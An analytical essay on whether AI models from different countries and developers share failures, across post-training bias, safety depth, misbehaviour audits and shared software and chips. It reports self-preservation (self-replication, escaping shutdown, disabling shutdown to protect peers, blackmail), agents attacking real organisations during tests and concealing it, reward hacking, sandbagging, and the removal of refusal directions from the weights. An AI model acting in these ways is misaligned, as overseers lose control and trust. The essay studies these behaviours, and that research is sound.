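Some developers of open-weight models publish both the base model and the finished assistant, so the two can be compared directly. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven such pairs, four Chinese, two American and one French. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and which less. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answers to these two questions were generally consistent, and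 reversed the order of the countries to cancel out any preference for the one named first.

Six of the seven base models were nearly neutral between countries. After post-training, six of the seven families had shifted toward their maker's side. The three Western families moved against China, and all the Chinese families except Yi moved in its favour. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most, from a base model that was neutral about China to an assistant that favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1. The other Chinese assistants, Baichuan, GLM and Yi, ended close to neutral or slightly against China. With only seven families, a split as lopsided as six to one would arise by chance about one time in eight. The French model, Mistral, became favourable to France only in French, and that result is uncertain because the model often failed to give a usable answer.

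Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training creates national bias. If so, a national team that adapts a foreign base model would have less bias to remove than one that adapts a post-trained version. AI Singapore's vision-language model, for example, may have inherited national bias from Alibaba's post-training along with its capabilities.

An older kind of experiment gives reason to doubt that neutral base models are blank. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They trained two base models on each of two sets of instruction examples, using three random seeds. They scored every model on 32 biases and checked which models resembled each other.

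Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. On a clustering score that runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028 and grouping them at random gave 0.014. All three scores are low, so the base explains only part of the pattern. The researchers found the same ordering in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

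The base models showed few biases. Both scored close to zero on one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. After their usual post-training, one scored −0.32 and the other +0.50. Most models kept the direction typical of their base even when the instruction data was swapped. So a base model can look neutral and still determine which way post-training moves it.

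Bladon and Bent concede that their base models could have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal, and they did not swap post-training between families. If Alibaba's post-training made Llama favour China as strongly as it made Qwen, that would settle the question for this kind of bias. Until someone tries this, the fairest reading is that loyalty to a country comes mostly from post-training and habits of reasoning come more from the base. Itzhak and colleagues used small models and light fine-tuning, so heavier post-training might have weakened the base's influence on those habits.

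*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) suggests that a single model can get biases from both its base model and its fine-tuning data. It scores the depth of each bias in a fine-tuned version of the American open model Olmo 3. When asked to choose a random popular butterfly, the fine-tuned model always answered "Monarch", which the base model already strongly preferred. The deeper a bias, the more often the fine-tuned model's favourite answer matched the base model's. Shallower biases more often came from examples in the fine-tuning data.

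When national models are each biased towards their own country, their different errors do not make anyone safer. Suppose two rival governments ask their own models who was to blame for a clash at sea, and each model favours its own side. The models contradict each other, so a test for correlated errors would count them as diverse. But each government is told the other was more to blame, so both become more likely to escalate. If both models had favoured the same country, the other government would at least have had a reason for restraint.

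### Tests of depth inside a model

Researchers can also look at where in an answer a trained behaviour operates. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so an answer that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared small assistants with their base models on harmful requests and found that the two differed mostly in the first few tokens. A base model with no safety training seemed almost as safe as the assistant if its answer began with the words of a refusal. They called this shallow safety alignment. They also showed that training on answers that start badly and then recover extends the safety behaviour to later tokens, so the shallowness reflects common practice and can be avoided.

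That result describes models from 2023 and 2024, which answered immediately. Many newer models write long reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI trains some of its models to consult written safety rules as they reason. More of the decision happens before the visible answer starts. A national team that applies the older training method to a modern base model could still end up with shallow safety training.

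Also in 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues tested activations instead, and found that refusal in 13 open-weight assistants depended largely on one direction in the models' activations. Removing that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Their other abilities hardly changed. In 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions control refusal, some of them independent of each other. Refusal still seems to be a compact feature that someone with the weights can alter separately from the rest of the model.

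This matters for national post-training because refusals are the part that governments most often want to set for themselves. If a few directions control refusals, two countries can give the same base model opposite lists of forbidden subjects and leave nearly everything else in common. The finding doesn't necessarily extend to other dispositions, such as a willingness to deceive, which may not be controlled by so few directions.

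Jiaming Ji and colleagues reported in 2024 that models resist post-training and tend to return towards their pre-training behaviour when trained further, even by a modest amount. This tendency, which they called elasticity, was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training. Clean training similarly weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but elasticity weakens behaviour that developers wanted.

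National models may be especially prone to such drift because teams keep updating them for new tasks. A ministry could approve a model's behavior in January, have a contractor train it on tax law in June, and then deploy a model that has lost part of its earlier training. Some national teams may lose a foreign developer's safety training this way. That could explain the Swedish model's high rate of harmful answers if its developers started from Meta's finished assistant, but the rate is equally consistent with their having started from the base model and never added much safety training.

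### Models with the censorship trained out

An attempt to remove a Chinese model's censorship offers a test of how deeply national post-training changes a model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects the original avoided. Perplexity reported that the model answered them and that its reasoning skills were nearly unchanged. If the censorship had been closely linked to the model's general abilities, removing it should have damaged them.

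The removal was less complete in a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version that Perplexity also released. Later in 2025, Can Rager and colleagues found that this model was mostly uncensored, but that a compressed copy again gave refusals in line with the Chinese government's positions. Compression rounds the weights to save memory and should barely change behaviour, so the returning refusals suggest that the extra training had suppressed the old behaviour without removing it. A government that buys a "decensored" foreign model should therefore test the exact copy it will run.

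DeepSeek had made the smaller, 70-billion-parameter model by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so Chinese political refusals had reached an American base through distillation alone. Political taboos evidently transfer easily between bases, in both directions.

A model's politics also includes more than whether it will answer forbidden questions. If state media in the pre-training text have made a model more favourable to Chinese institutions, as Waight and colleagues found, training it to answer questions about Tiananmen Square would not necessarily change how it describes a trade dispute.

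### When adaptation goes deeper

Most experiments that support the thin-layer view used light post-training, but some models now receive much more. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards the outcome of a long piece of work, such as a program that passes its tests, so it affects the model's decisions throughout the work and not just its opening words. So much training probably changes the dispositions that a model acquired in pre-training.

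Deeper post-training does not necessarily make models more different, however. Laboratories everywhere use reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and software use, because a computer can check the results. If those tasks reward the same shortcuts, models from different countries may learn them even when built on separate bases. National teams also rarely have the computing power for reinforcement learning, so many would inherit the effects of a foreign laboratory's training along with its weights.

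Continued pre-training is more likely to produce real differences, since it should reach knowledge and associations that a few million example answers don't change. Humain's trillion tokens of Arabic would be about 3% of a corpus the size of Qwen3's, but they came last, and later training tends to have an outsized effect. Because humain-m3 and MiniMax-M3 share their starting weights, giving both models Haslett and colleagues' surveys would show how much the extra text changed the model's values. A test like Itzhak and colleagues' would show how much it changed the model's reasoning habits.

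Tests of how well models know a country offer indirect evidence about how much adaptation is enough. In tests by Chae and colleagues, GPT-4o scored about 16 points more than Naver's HyperCLOVA X on questions about Korea and about 27 points more than the Thai adaptation of Llama on questions about Thailand. They also cite earlier work in which further training on Korean text did not reliably improve a model's knowledge of Korean culture. Chinese models, whose developers have far more native text and larger budgets, do better on questions about their own country. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, gave ten models 629 questions on traditional Chinese culture, and the Chinese models scored 6.5 to 16.4 points higher on average, depending on the type of question. The margin was widest on short-answer questions without options. Six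 Chinese and four American models are a small sample, but the contrast with Korea and Thailand suggests that building or adapting a model for a country adds little knowledge of that country without a great deal of training.

Two countries that post-train the same base in the usual way can therefore expect their models to differ in manner, in which subjects they avoid, in how readily they refuse harmful requests, and sometimes in which country they favour. They should expect the models to share most of their knowledge, many biases in reasoning and probably a broad moral outlook, which even models with separate bases have in common. Differences in knowledge and reasoning would do more to prevent shared accidents. If both models misjudge a reactor alarm, it doesn't help that they differ over which protests they will discuss. The most dangerous shared fault is likely to be one that neither government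 thought to train against.

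## Whether models from different developers misbehave in the same ways

Models with separate weights could still learn the same bad behaviours, because developers everywhere train them in similar ways. Separate national programmes would then do little to prevent the joint breakdown that Christiano described. If bad behaviour depends more on chance differences between training runs, separate models should misbehave in different ways, but two models from one company might then differ as much as a French and a Korean model do.

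### Common pressures and accidents of training

Reinforcement learning is the best reason to expect models from different developers to misbehave in the same ways. A model can pass automatic programming tests by writing a correct program, but also by altering the tests or writing code that handles only the cases in them. If this cheating goes undetected, training reinforces it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen at any developer whose tests have gaps.

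Training on long autonomous tasks adds another pressure to misbehave. An agent that works for hours runs into missing permissions, locked files and failed connections, and it earns its reward only if it gets past them. Such training may not teach it to distinguish accidental obstacles from deliberate limits. An agent also can't finish a task after it is shut down, so avoiding shutdown could help with almost any goal.

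Developers also train models to win approval. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, found that the most widespread bad traits in 13 models were sycophancy (pleasing the user at the expense of truth or safety) and a bias towards AI's interests over people's. They suggest that training for approval produces sycophancy, and that the growing amount of AI-written training data contributes to the bias. Both causes would affect developers in every country.

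When a network learns to minimise squared error, its average error on new data has three parts: bias, which all copies of the network share; variance, which is how much the predictions of separately trained copies differ; and noise in the data. Experiments around 2020 found that variance rises as networks grow, peaks and then falls. If the same holds for language models, large models trained on similar data should behave more alike than small ones.

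Those experiments tested networks on data much like their training data, but separately trained copies can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. In 2019 R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's language model BERT on the same examples, changing only random details of the training. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor (it does not), scores ranged from 0 to 66%. Resisting shutdown is more like the second test, because models seldom face shutdown in ordinary training. However, BERT is tiny by current standards, and nobody can afford to train a leading model 100 times.

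Outsiders comparing models from different developers usually get one finished model of each kind, so they can't tell whether two models differ because of the companies' methods or because of chance. Smaller experiments can repeat a training run to see how much the results vary by chance. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which studies how reward hacking grows into wider misbehaviour, does four or five reinforcement learning runs per setting and reports each result as well as the average.

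### Audits of American, Chinese and French models

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which AI agents deliberately harm the organisation they work for. It tested 16 models from several developers, including DeepSeek. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a later auditing framework, the tests placed models in hypothetical companies and put them under pressure to preserve themselves. Some agents learned that the company planned to replace them, and others that its new strategy conflicted with their assigned goal. Models from every developer at least sometimes chose harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets to a competitor. Huang and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 chose such acts even after acknowledging that they were unethical.

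The study is the best-known evidence that such behaviour is not limited to one company's models. But Anthropic deliberately designed the scenarios to leave the agents almost no harmless options. Models that behave alike under those conditions might still behave differently in a crisis that offers more choices.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has compared models from several countries twice. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 Chinese, American and French models for seven kinds of risk and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone. On deception and self-replication, most models were in the green zone, and the exceptions were certain reasoning models.

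Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published the second round under the same title. In one test, the researchers told each agent that it was running as a service on a group of computers and had to stay available, while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies. Across 21 set-ups, the agents launched at least one new copy of themselves in 62% of attempts on average, but rates for individual set-ups ranged from 0 to 100%. Only seven set-ups ever escaped by moving the service somewhere the process could not reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of attempts, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 50%.

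Models with a common origin differed about as much as models from different companies. DeepSeek-V3 tried to create more than three copies of itself in 80% of attempts, while DeepSeek-R1, which the company trained from the same base model, never did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped in 70% of attempts without extended reasoning and 40% with it, using identical weights. These rates are only a rough measure of disposition. The instructions required the agent to stay available, so an agent that copied itself was partly following them, and escaping took skill. R1 checked the state of its service in only 40% of attempts, so incompetence may partly explain why it never tried to make that many copies.

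A second test in the same round shows much more agreement. The agents kept a memory of past work that had earned good ratings and consulted it on new cases. Such a memory can teach a bad shortcut, for example that customers give high ratings to agents who offer refunds without authority. The researchers tested eleven models on 40 cases in four subjects. These are the percentages of unsafe answers once the agents had a memory:

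| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 63 |
| Grok 4 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 78 |
| Seven Chinese models, average | 90 | 97 | 69 | 39 | 74 |
| Seven Chinese models, range | 80–100 | 90–100 | 50–80 | 30–50 | 65–80 |

Without the memory, almost none of the models gave unsafe answers in service, medicine or finance. With it, ten models from eight developers gave unsafe answers at similar rates. The three American models among them averaged 72%, almost the same as the Chinese ones. Claude, the eleventh model, was the only exception, so the difference depended on the developer rather than the country. If a catastrophe required all eleven to fail, Claude would have been enough to prevent it in these cases, as long as someone was relying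 on it.

In the next test, Claude failed about as often as the other models. The agents searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software to use, and the researchers had put malicious code in what they found. Each of the eleven models went ahead in 82% to 95% of the 371 cases, Claude in 86%. MiniMax-M2.1 and GPT-5.2 did so least often, but their failure rates were still high enough that there must be at least 66% of cases in which both failed.

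The researchers then added a reminder to treat downloaded code as possibly unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 95% to 3%, Claude's from 86% to 3% and GPT-5.2's from 84% to 21%. Grok 4's fell only to 70%, and the six Chinese models in this comparison stayed between 60% and 89%. A fault that looked nearly universal was therefore much easier to correct in some models than in others. One Google model judged the answers in both tests, so any quirk in its judgement could have made the results look more alike than they were.

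Huang and colleagues looked at more traits. Their 13 models were ten Chinese and three American, and they scored each on 13 traits using 29 sets of tasks. The scores differed most where the danger is greatest:

- Many models scored around or above 0.5 for sycophancy and for bias towards AI.
- Scores for self-preservation and seeking power were lower on average and varied a good deal.
- The models averaged 0.71 for recognising their situation, including whether somebody was monitoring them, but only 0.18 for deliberately underperforming and 0.21 for sabotaging controls. The last two varied widely between models.

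Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models most aware of monitoring, but was much less willing than Gemini 3 Pro to act against it. Step-by-step reasoning raised the scores for bad motives by 18% to 33% in the three Qwen models tested with and without it.

Five of the 13 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the sample is less varied than 13 unrelated models would be. In some scenarios, misbehaving was also close to following instructions. In one, the agent's instructions told it to hide a copy of a dangerous program before deleting the original. A model that complies may only be following orders, which is a risk in itself but is weak evidence of what the model would do on its own initiative.

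Another audit, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models protect other AI systems from shutdown. Five American and three Chinese models worked alongside another agent whose record would lead to its shutdown. All eight protected it at times, for example by inflating its marks, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. The rate of such behaviour reached 99% in some cases.

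*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of those models, mostly confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran its own Gemini test without changing anything, its results changed too, possibly because Google had altered the model. More reasoning made Gemini more likely to protect the other agent, but made GPT-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 less likely to. The models also protected a human colleague who faced dismissal about as much as they protected an AI agent, so the behaviour may be a general reluctance to harm a colleague, which is a separate matter from whether AI systems would cooperate with each other against people.

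The replication also followed one small American model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of post-training. Its total rate of misbehaviour barely changed (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%), but the mix of misbehaviours did. Copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A national team that trains away one kind of misbehaviour could see another increase, although a single small model is weak evidence for this.

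### Emergent misalignment

Training data on one subject can change how a model behaves on others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and praised the idea of AI ruling over people, in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect, which the researchers called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It disappeared when the examples gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class. The training apparently taught the models something about what kind of assistant they were, as well as how to write insecure code.

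Liu and colleagues in Shanghai tested the same idea on models from ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Google. They fine-tuned each on wrong answers in mathematics, programming or medicine, then tested its honesty on unrelated subjects. Dishonesty rose in all four, and subtle errors often raised it as much as obvious ones. It still rose in all four when only 1% of the fine-tuning data were bad medical answers and the rest was clean, by about 30 percentage points in Alibaba's model and 24 in ByteDance's.

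These increases are measured against the original models, and some of them may come from the fine-tuning itself, even on clean data. Still, all four companies' models changed in the same direction, so separate development offers little protection if national teams train on the same flawed data. If their data differ, the size of the effect will probably differ too.

Training on user feedback can have a similar effect even when the data contains no wrong answers. The Shanghai researchers simulated biased users, then trained models on the conversations those users had liked, and the models became more dishonest. A ministry that fine-tuned an assistant on its officials' ratings could also push it toward dishonesty if the officials preferred agreeable answers.

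Reward hacking is the most worrying cause because it arises in normal training. A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may begin to misbehave more widely, much as Betley's models did after training on insecure code. *Shallow Beliefs* concluded that first fine-tuning a model on specially written documents did not prevent this. Had this simple precaution worked, national teams could have adopted it easily. Without it, any laboratory that relies heavily on automatic tests may face the same problem, though its severity could differ between training runs.

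### Real systems attacked during tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers' agents attacked real organisations during security evaluations that asked them to break into practice targets. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to find out how the evaluation was scored, which fits the argument that rewarding models for passing tests teaches them to target the test. But about 500 of the agents did not join, so even agents from one developer in one situation did not all act alike.

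Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Agents running on Meta's and Google's models also entered real systems, and both of those cases involved the same contractor, the AI security company Irregular.

Four American developers had similar incidents in one year, but these may not reflect a disposition common to all leading models. An attack of this kind requires both an agent willing to go beyond its task and a path from the test to the internet. A contractor that leaves such a path open can cause incidents with any client's model. The Meta and Google cases therefore count as less than two independent observations of whether models have similar dispositions. They are closer to a common-mode failure caused by the testing arrangements. The models also played a part, since an agent with an open path still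 has to use it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally made a fairer comparison by giving several models the same opportunity to misbehave. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the attempts covered seven models, with internet access on and the filters against cyber misuse off. In ten attempts, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none.

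If all seven models had been equally inclined to act this way, the 19 actions would probably have been less concentrated in one model. But the split of 17 to 2 exaggerates the difference, because one agent can take several actions in a single attempt, and a more capable agent has more chances to do harm. The low count for GPT-5.6 Sol also contrasts with the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face two weeks earlier, which suggests that a model that rarely misbehaves in one test may do so often in another.

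It is also unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. AISI reported that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real harm. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a genuine open-source project. Two models could have identical records even if one mistook real targets for practice ones and the other knew they were real and carried on. The first made an error that better labelling of the test might prevent, while the second had a worse disposition.

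Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI and a second testing organisation had found more attempts by OpenAI and Anthropic models to compromise outside systems, some of them successful. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and concealed this. A list of known cases can't show how often each model misbehaves, because a widely used model will appear more often than a rarely used one that misbehaves at the same rate.

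The developers in the break-ins above were all American, but this is weak evidence that Chinese or other national models are safer, since most of the disclosures came from American companies and organisations that test their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR had unusual access, including to the models' private reasoning, but tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the companies. Its conclusion therefore describes the industry as a whole and does not show how much the four companies' agents differed.

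### What researchers would have to measure

Littlewood and Miller's formula allows a rough estimate, from the memory test, of how often two models misbehave on the same occasions, which average rates can't show. The estimate is found by multiplying the two models' rates of unsafe answers in each of the four subjects, then averaging the products. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 would both give unsafe answers in 60% of cases, compared with 50% if their failures were independent (62.5% × 80%). The implied pairwise correlation, ρ, is about 0.5. Two American models, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, would both give unsafe answers in 61% of cases, compared with 58% if their failures were independent, and ρ is about 0.2.

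The estimate is based on only ten cases per subject and assumes that the models' failures are independent within each subject. If both models tend to fail on the same cases, the true correlation is higher. Auditors could make this assumption unnecessary by publishing which cases each model failed, as the exam leaderboards do.

Two models that each fail 95% of the time will both fail at least 90% of the time, whatever ρ is. So for the malicious code test, lowering the failure rate with a reminder would help far more than making the models fail on different cases.

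Researchers would also need to check whether models from different developers differ more than models from repeated training runs of one recipe. If two runs of a Korean recipe differ as much as a Korean model and a French one, a government could get the same diversity by training its own model twice. Researchers could test this at modest cost by training a few small models several times on each of several national teams' data, though large models might behave differently.

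Every model in the comparison needs the same tools, instructions and internet access, and enough attempts to tell rare misbehavior from none. Some scenarios should offer harmless alternatives, and in others circumstances should change suddenly, as they would in the crisis Christiano imagined. Jo and colleagues' objection also applies, because if almost any agent would misbehave in a scenario, joint failures there are little evidence of a shared character.

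The hardest problem is that models may recognise when they are being tested. The average situational awareness score of 0.71 that Huang and colleagues report suggests that many leading models can often do so. If several models behave well only when they detect monitoring, audits will make all of them look better behaved than they are and could miss a tendency to misbehave that they share.

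## Training frameworks, compute kernels and chips as shared points of failure

Two models with unrelated weights and different dispositions can still fail together if the same faulty software runs both. A model needs other programs to load its weights onto chips, carry out the calculations and turn the results into text, and national teams write few of those programs themselves. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed computers, so people noticed immediately, but a fault in AI software can leave a model running with slightly wrong output.

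### The layers beneath a model

Engineers use a training framework to describe a network and train it. The most popular is PyTorch, which Meta created and an independent foundation now manages. Large models also need software, such as Nvidia's Megatron, that divides the work among thousands of chips. After training, serving software such as vLLM or SGLang loads the weights, groups requests from many users into batches and returns the answers.

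Frameworks and serving software use compute kernels for the arithmetic. Engineers write kernels for a particular type of chip, or a compiler generates them from more general code. Matrix multiplication and attention make up most of a language model's work, so a small number of kernels do most of the calculation. A driver, the program that controls the chip, starts the kernels.

Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips each have their own versions of some layers and share others:

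| Layer | Nvidia | Google TPU | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework | PyTorch, often with Megatron | Mainly JAX | PyTorch through an adapter, or Huawei's MindSpore |
| Serving software | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | Google's own, or vLLM | vLLM through a plug-in, or Huawei's own |
| Kernels and compiler | CUDA libraries | XLA | CANN |
| Chip manufacturer | TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC | Mainly SMIC (China) |

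*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) puts Nvidia's share of the GPU market at almost 90%, a figure that excludes TPUs. Shares are harder to measure for frameworks and serving software, because anyone can download them for free and install them on any number of machines. Governments may not even know which components they depend on. Hopkins and colleagues note that firms in AI supply chains often disclose little about their suppliers.

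TSMC makes the leading chips of both Nvidia and Google, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the fast memory these chips need. An earthquake or blockade in Taiwan would cause a worldwide shortage of new chips, but installed chips would keep working. Shared software and chip designs are more likely than a supply disruption to make models malfunction at the same time.

### Mistakes that produce no error message

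In October 2024 engineers realised that several popular training libraries had been miscalculating a model's average error for years. A batch of training examples often doesn't fit into a chip's memory, so the software processes it in pieces and adds up the adjustments. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that the correct average is the total error over all the pieces divided by the total number of tokens. The faulty code averaged the error within each piece and then averaged those averages.

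If one piece has 10 tokens and another has 90, each token should count for 1% of the result. With the faulty code, each token in the short piece counts for 5% and each token in the long piece for about 0.56%.

*Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post by the training software company Unsloth, reports that a researcher first noticed the gradient accumulation bug in 2021. The developer muellerzr wrote in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) that most training frameworks had critical issues of this kind. Unsloth claimed that the bug harmed everyone's training, including pre-training. But its own proof shows no error when all the texts are equally long, and developers usually cut pre-training text into equal blocks.

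The gradient-accumulation bug should therefore have done the most harm in fine-tuning, where examples vary in length. Most national adaptations rely on fine-tuning. Refusals are usually short, so two countries that fine-tuned unrelated base models with the same library could both have ended up with models that refused slightly too often. Neither Unsloth nor Hugging Face measured how the bug changed the answers of finished models.

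Similar faults can affect a model that is already in service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another, on Google's TPUs, sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so that an English answer could contain a Thai word. The third came from the XLA compiler and developed in stages:

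1. Claude calculated the probability of each possible next token in a 16-bit number format. To save time, the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits and left others alone.
2. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and that token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Engineers noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.
3. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. A fast routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

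The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints led to the investigation.

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Neither TPU fault affected customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, so differences in infrastructure contained these faults. But each type of chip needs its own code, so using three types also gave Anthropic more places for faults to arise. The symptoms differed between platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation and slowed the diagnosis.

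Chips can also miscalculate without warning, a problem called silent data corruption. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 chips, roughly what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, would contain about 16 faulty ones. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. These rates, which exclude undetected corruption, are similar even though Meta used Nvidia's chips and Google used its own.

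Ma and colleagues tested the effects of undetected errors by training identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The damage to each training step was usually small, and even on the worst machine the error never exceeded about 5% of the size of the correct adjustment. In pre-training, models from the faulty machines had similar error rates to those from healthy machines but different weights. In fine-tuning, some faulty machines caused sudden jumps in the model's error, which in some cases ruined the model.

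Simple checks catch few of the wrong values. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. Only 1.01% of the corrupted values were infinite or not valid numbers, which software can easily detect. About half were zeros, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers. A check might still catch more than 1% of defects, because one defect can corrupt many values and the check needs to find only one that is infinite or invalid. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) tested a remedy on small models and found that it added fairly little overhead. The software looks for suspicious updates to the weights and repeats the latest training step when it finds one.

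Silent data corruption is a weak cause of correlated failure because most of the defects behind it are specific to individual chips. A worn circuit in a Swiss data centre is unrelated to one in Seoul. If anything, random corruption makes models slightly less alike, because it pushes their training towards different weights.

An error in a chip's design is more dangerous than a defect in a single chip, because every chip of that design has it. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processors gave the same wrong answers to certain division problems. A similar error in an Nvidia chip could affect the French, Swiss and Korean models that rely on Nvidia hardware.

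### How one kernel fault could reach several countries

The following case is invented, but Anthropic's compiler bug shows that a fault can stay hidden except in certain configurations and escape ordinary tests.

1. An engineer adds a faster attention kernel for Nvidia chips to a widely used library. When a text exceeds a certain length, the kernel gives too little weight to its earliest tokens. The library's tests use shorter texts, so the kernel passes.
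2. Two serving programs adopt the kernel, one because its developers copied code from the other.
3. Agencies in Switzerland, South Korea and Japan install the new version within a few weeks of each other. The Swiss and Korean models have weights of their own, and the Japanese one descends from DeepSeek's. The kernel treats all three alike.
4. In each country, AI agents handle government payments. Their instructions begin with a rule that an official must approve any large transfer. As an agent's record of its work grows past the critical length, the kernel weakens the influence of that rule.
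5. The agents start to make large transfers without approval. Their writing remains fluent, and exams made up of short questions reveal nothing wrong.

Separate pre-training would not prevent this joint failure, because the fault is in the arithmetic. The models might fail differently, and one could forget the rule while another lost track of its task, but the failures would begin in the same weeks and on the same kind of work. A Korean agency that used Motif's model with Motif's own kernels could avoid the fault, and so could a Chinese agency that used Ascend chips.

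The consequences would last longer if the kernel had also run during training. Agencies can replace a faulty kernel in a serving program and restore correct behaviour the same day. But a fault present during training has shaped the weights, and correcting the kernel could even make the model worse, because the model has adapted to the fault.

### Security flaws in shared software and chips

In 2024 and 2025 the security company Oligo found almost the same unsafe code in serving software from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the startup Modular, and in vLLM and SGLang. The programs accepted network data without checking who had sent it, then decoded it in a way that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

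Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces the flaw's spread to copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with a note that its developers adapted it from vLLM, and Modular's server borrowed from both. Meta, vLLM, Nvidia and Modular fixed their versions between October 2024 and June 2025. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research system, Sarathi-Serve, still had the flaw. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. The original flaw's severity is disputable, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two scores for it, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

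The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made some of the same mistakes even though they worked separately, and the developers of serving software did not work separately. A government that ran its main model on vLLM and a backup on SGLang, in case one program had a flaw, would have had the same flaw in both.

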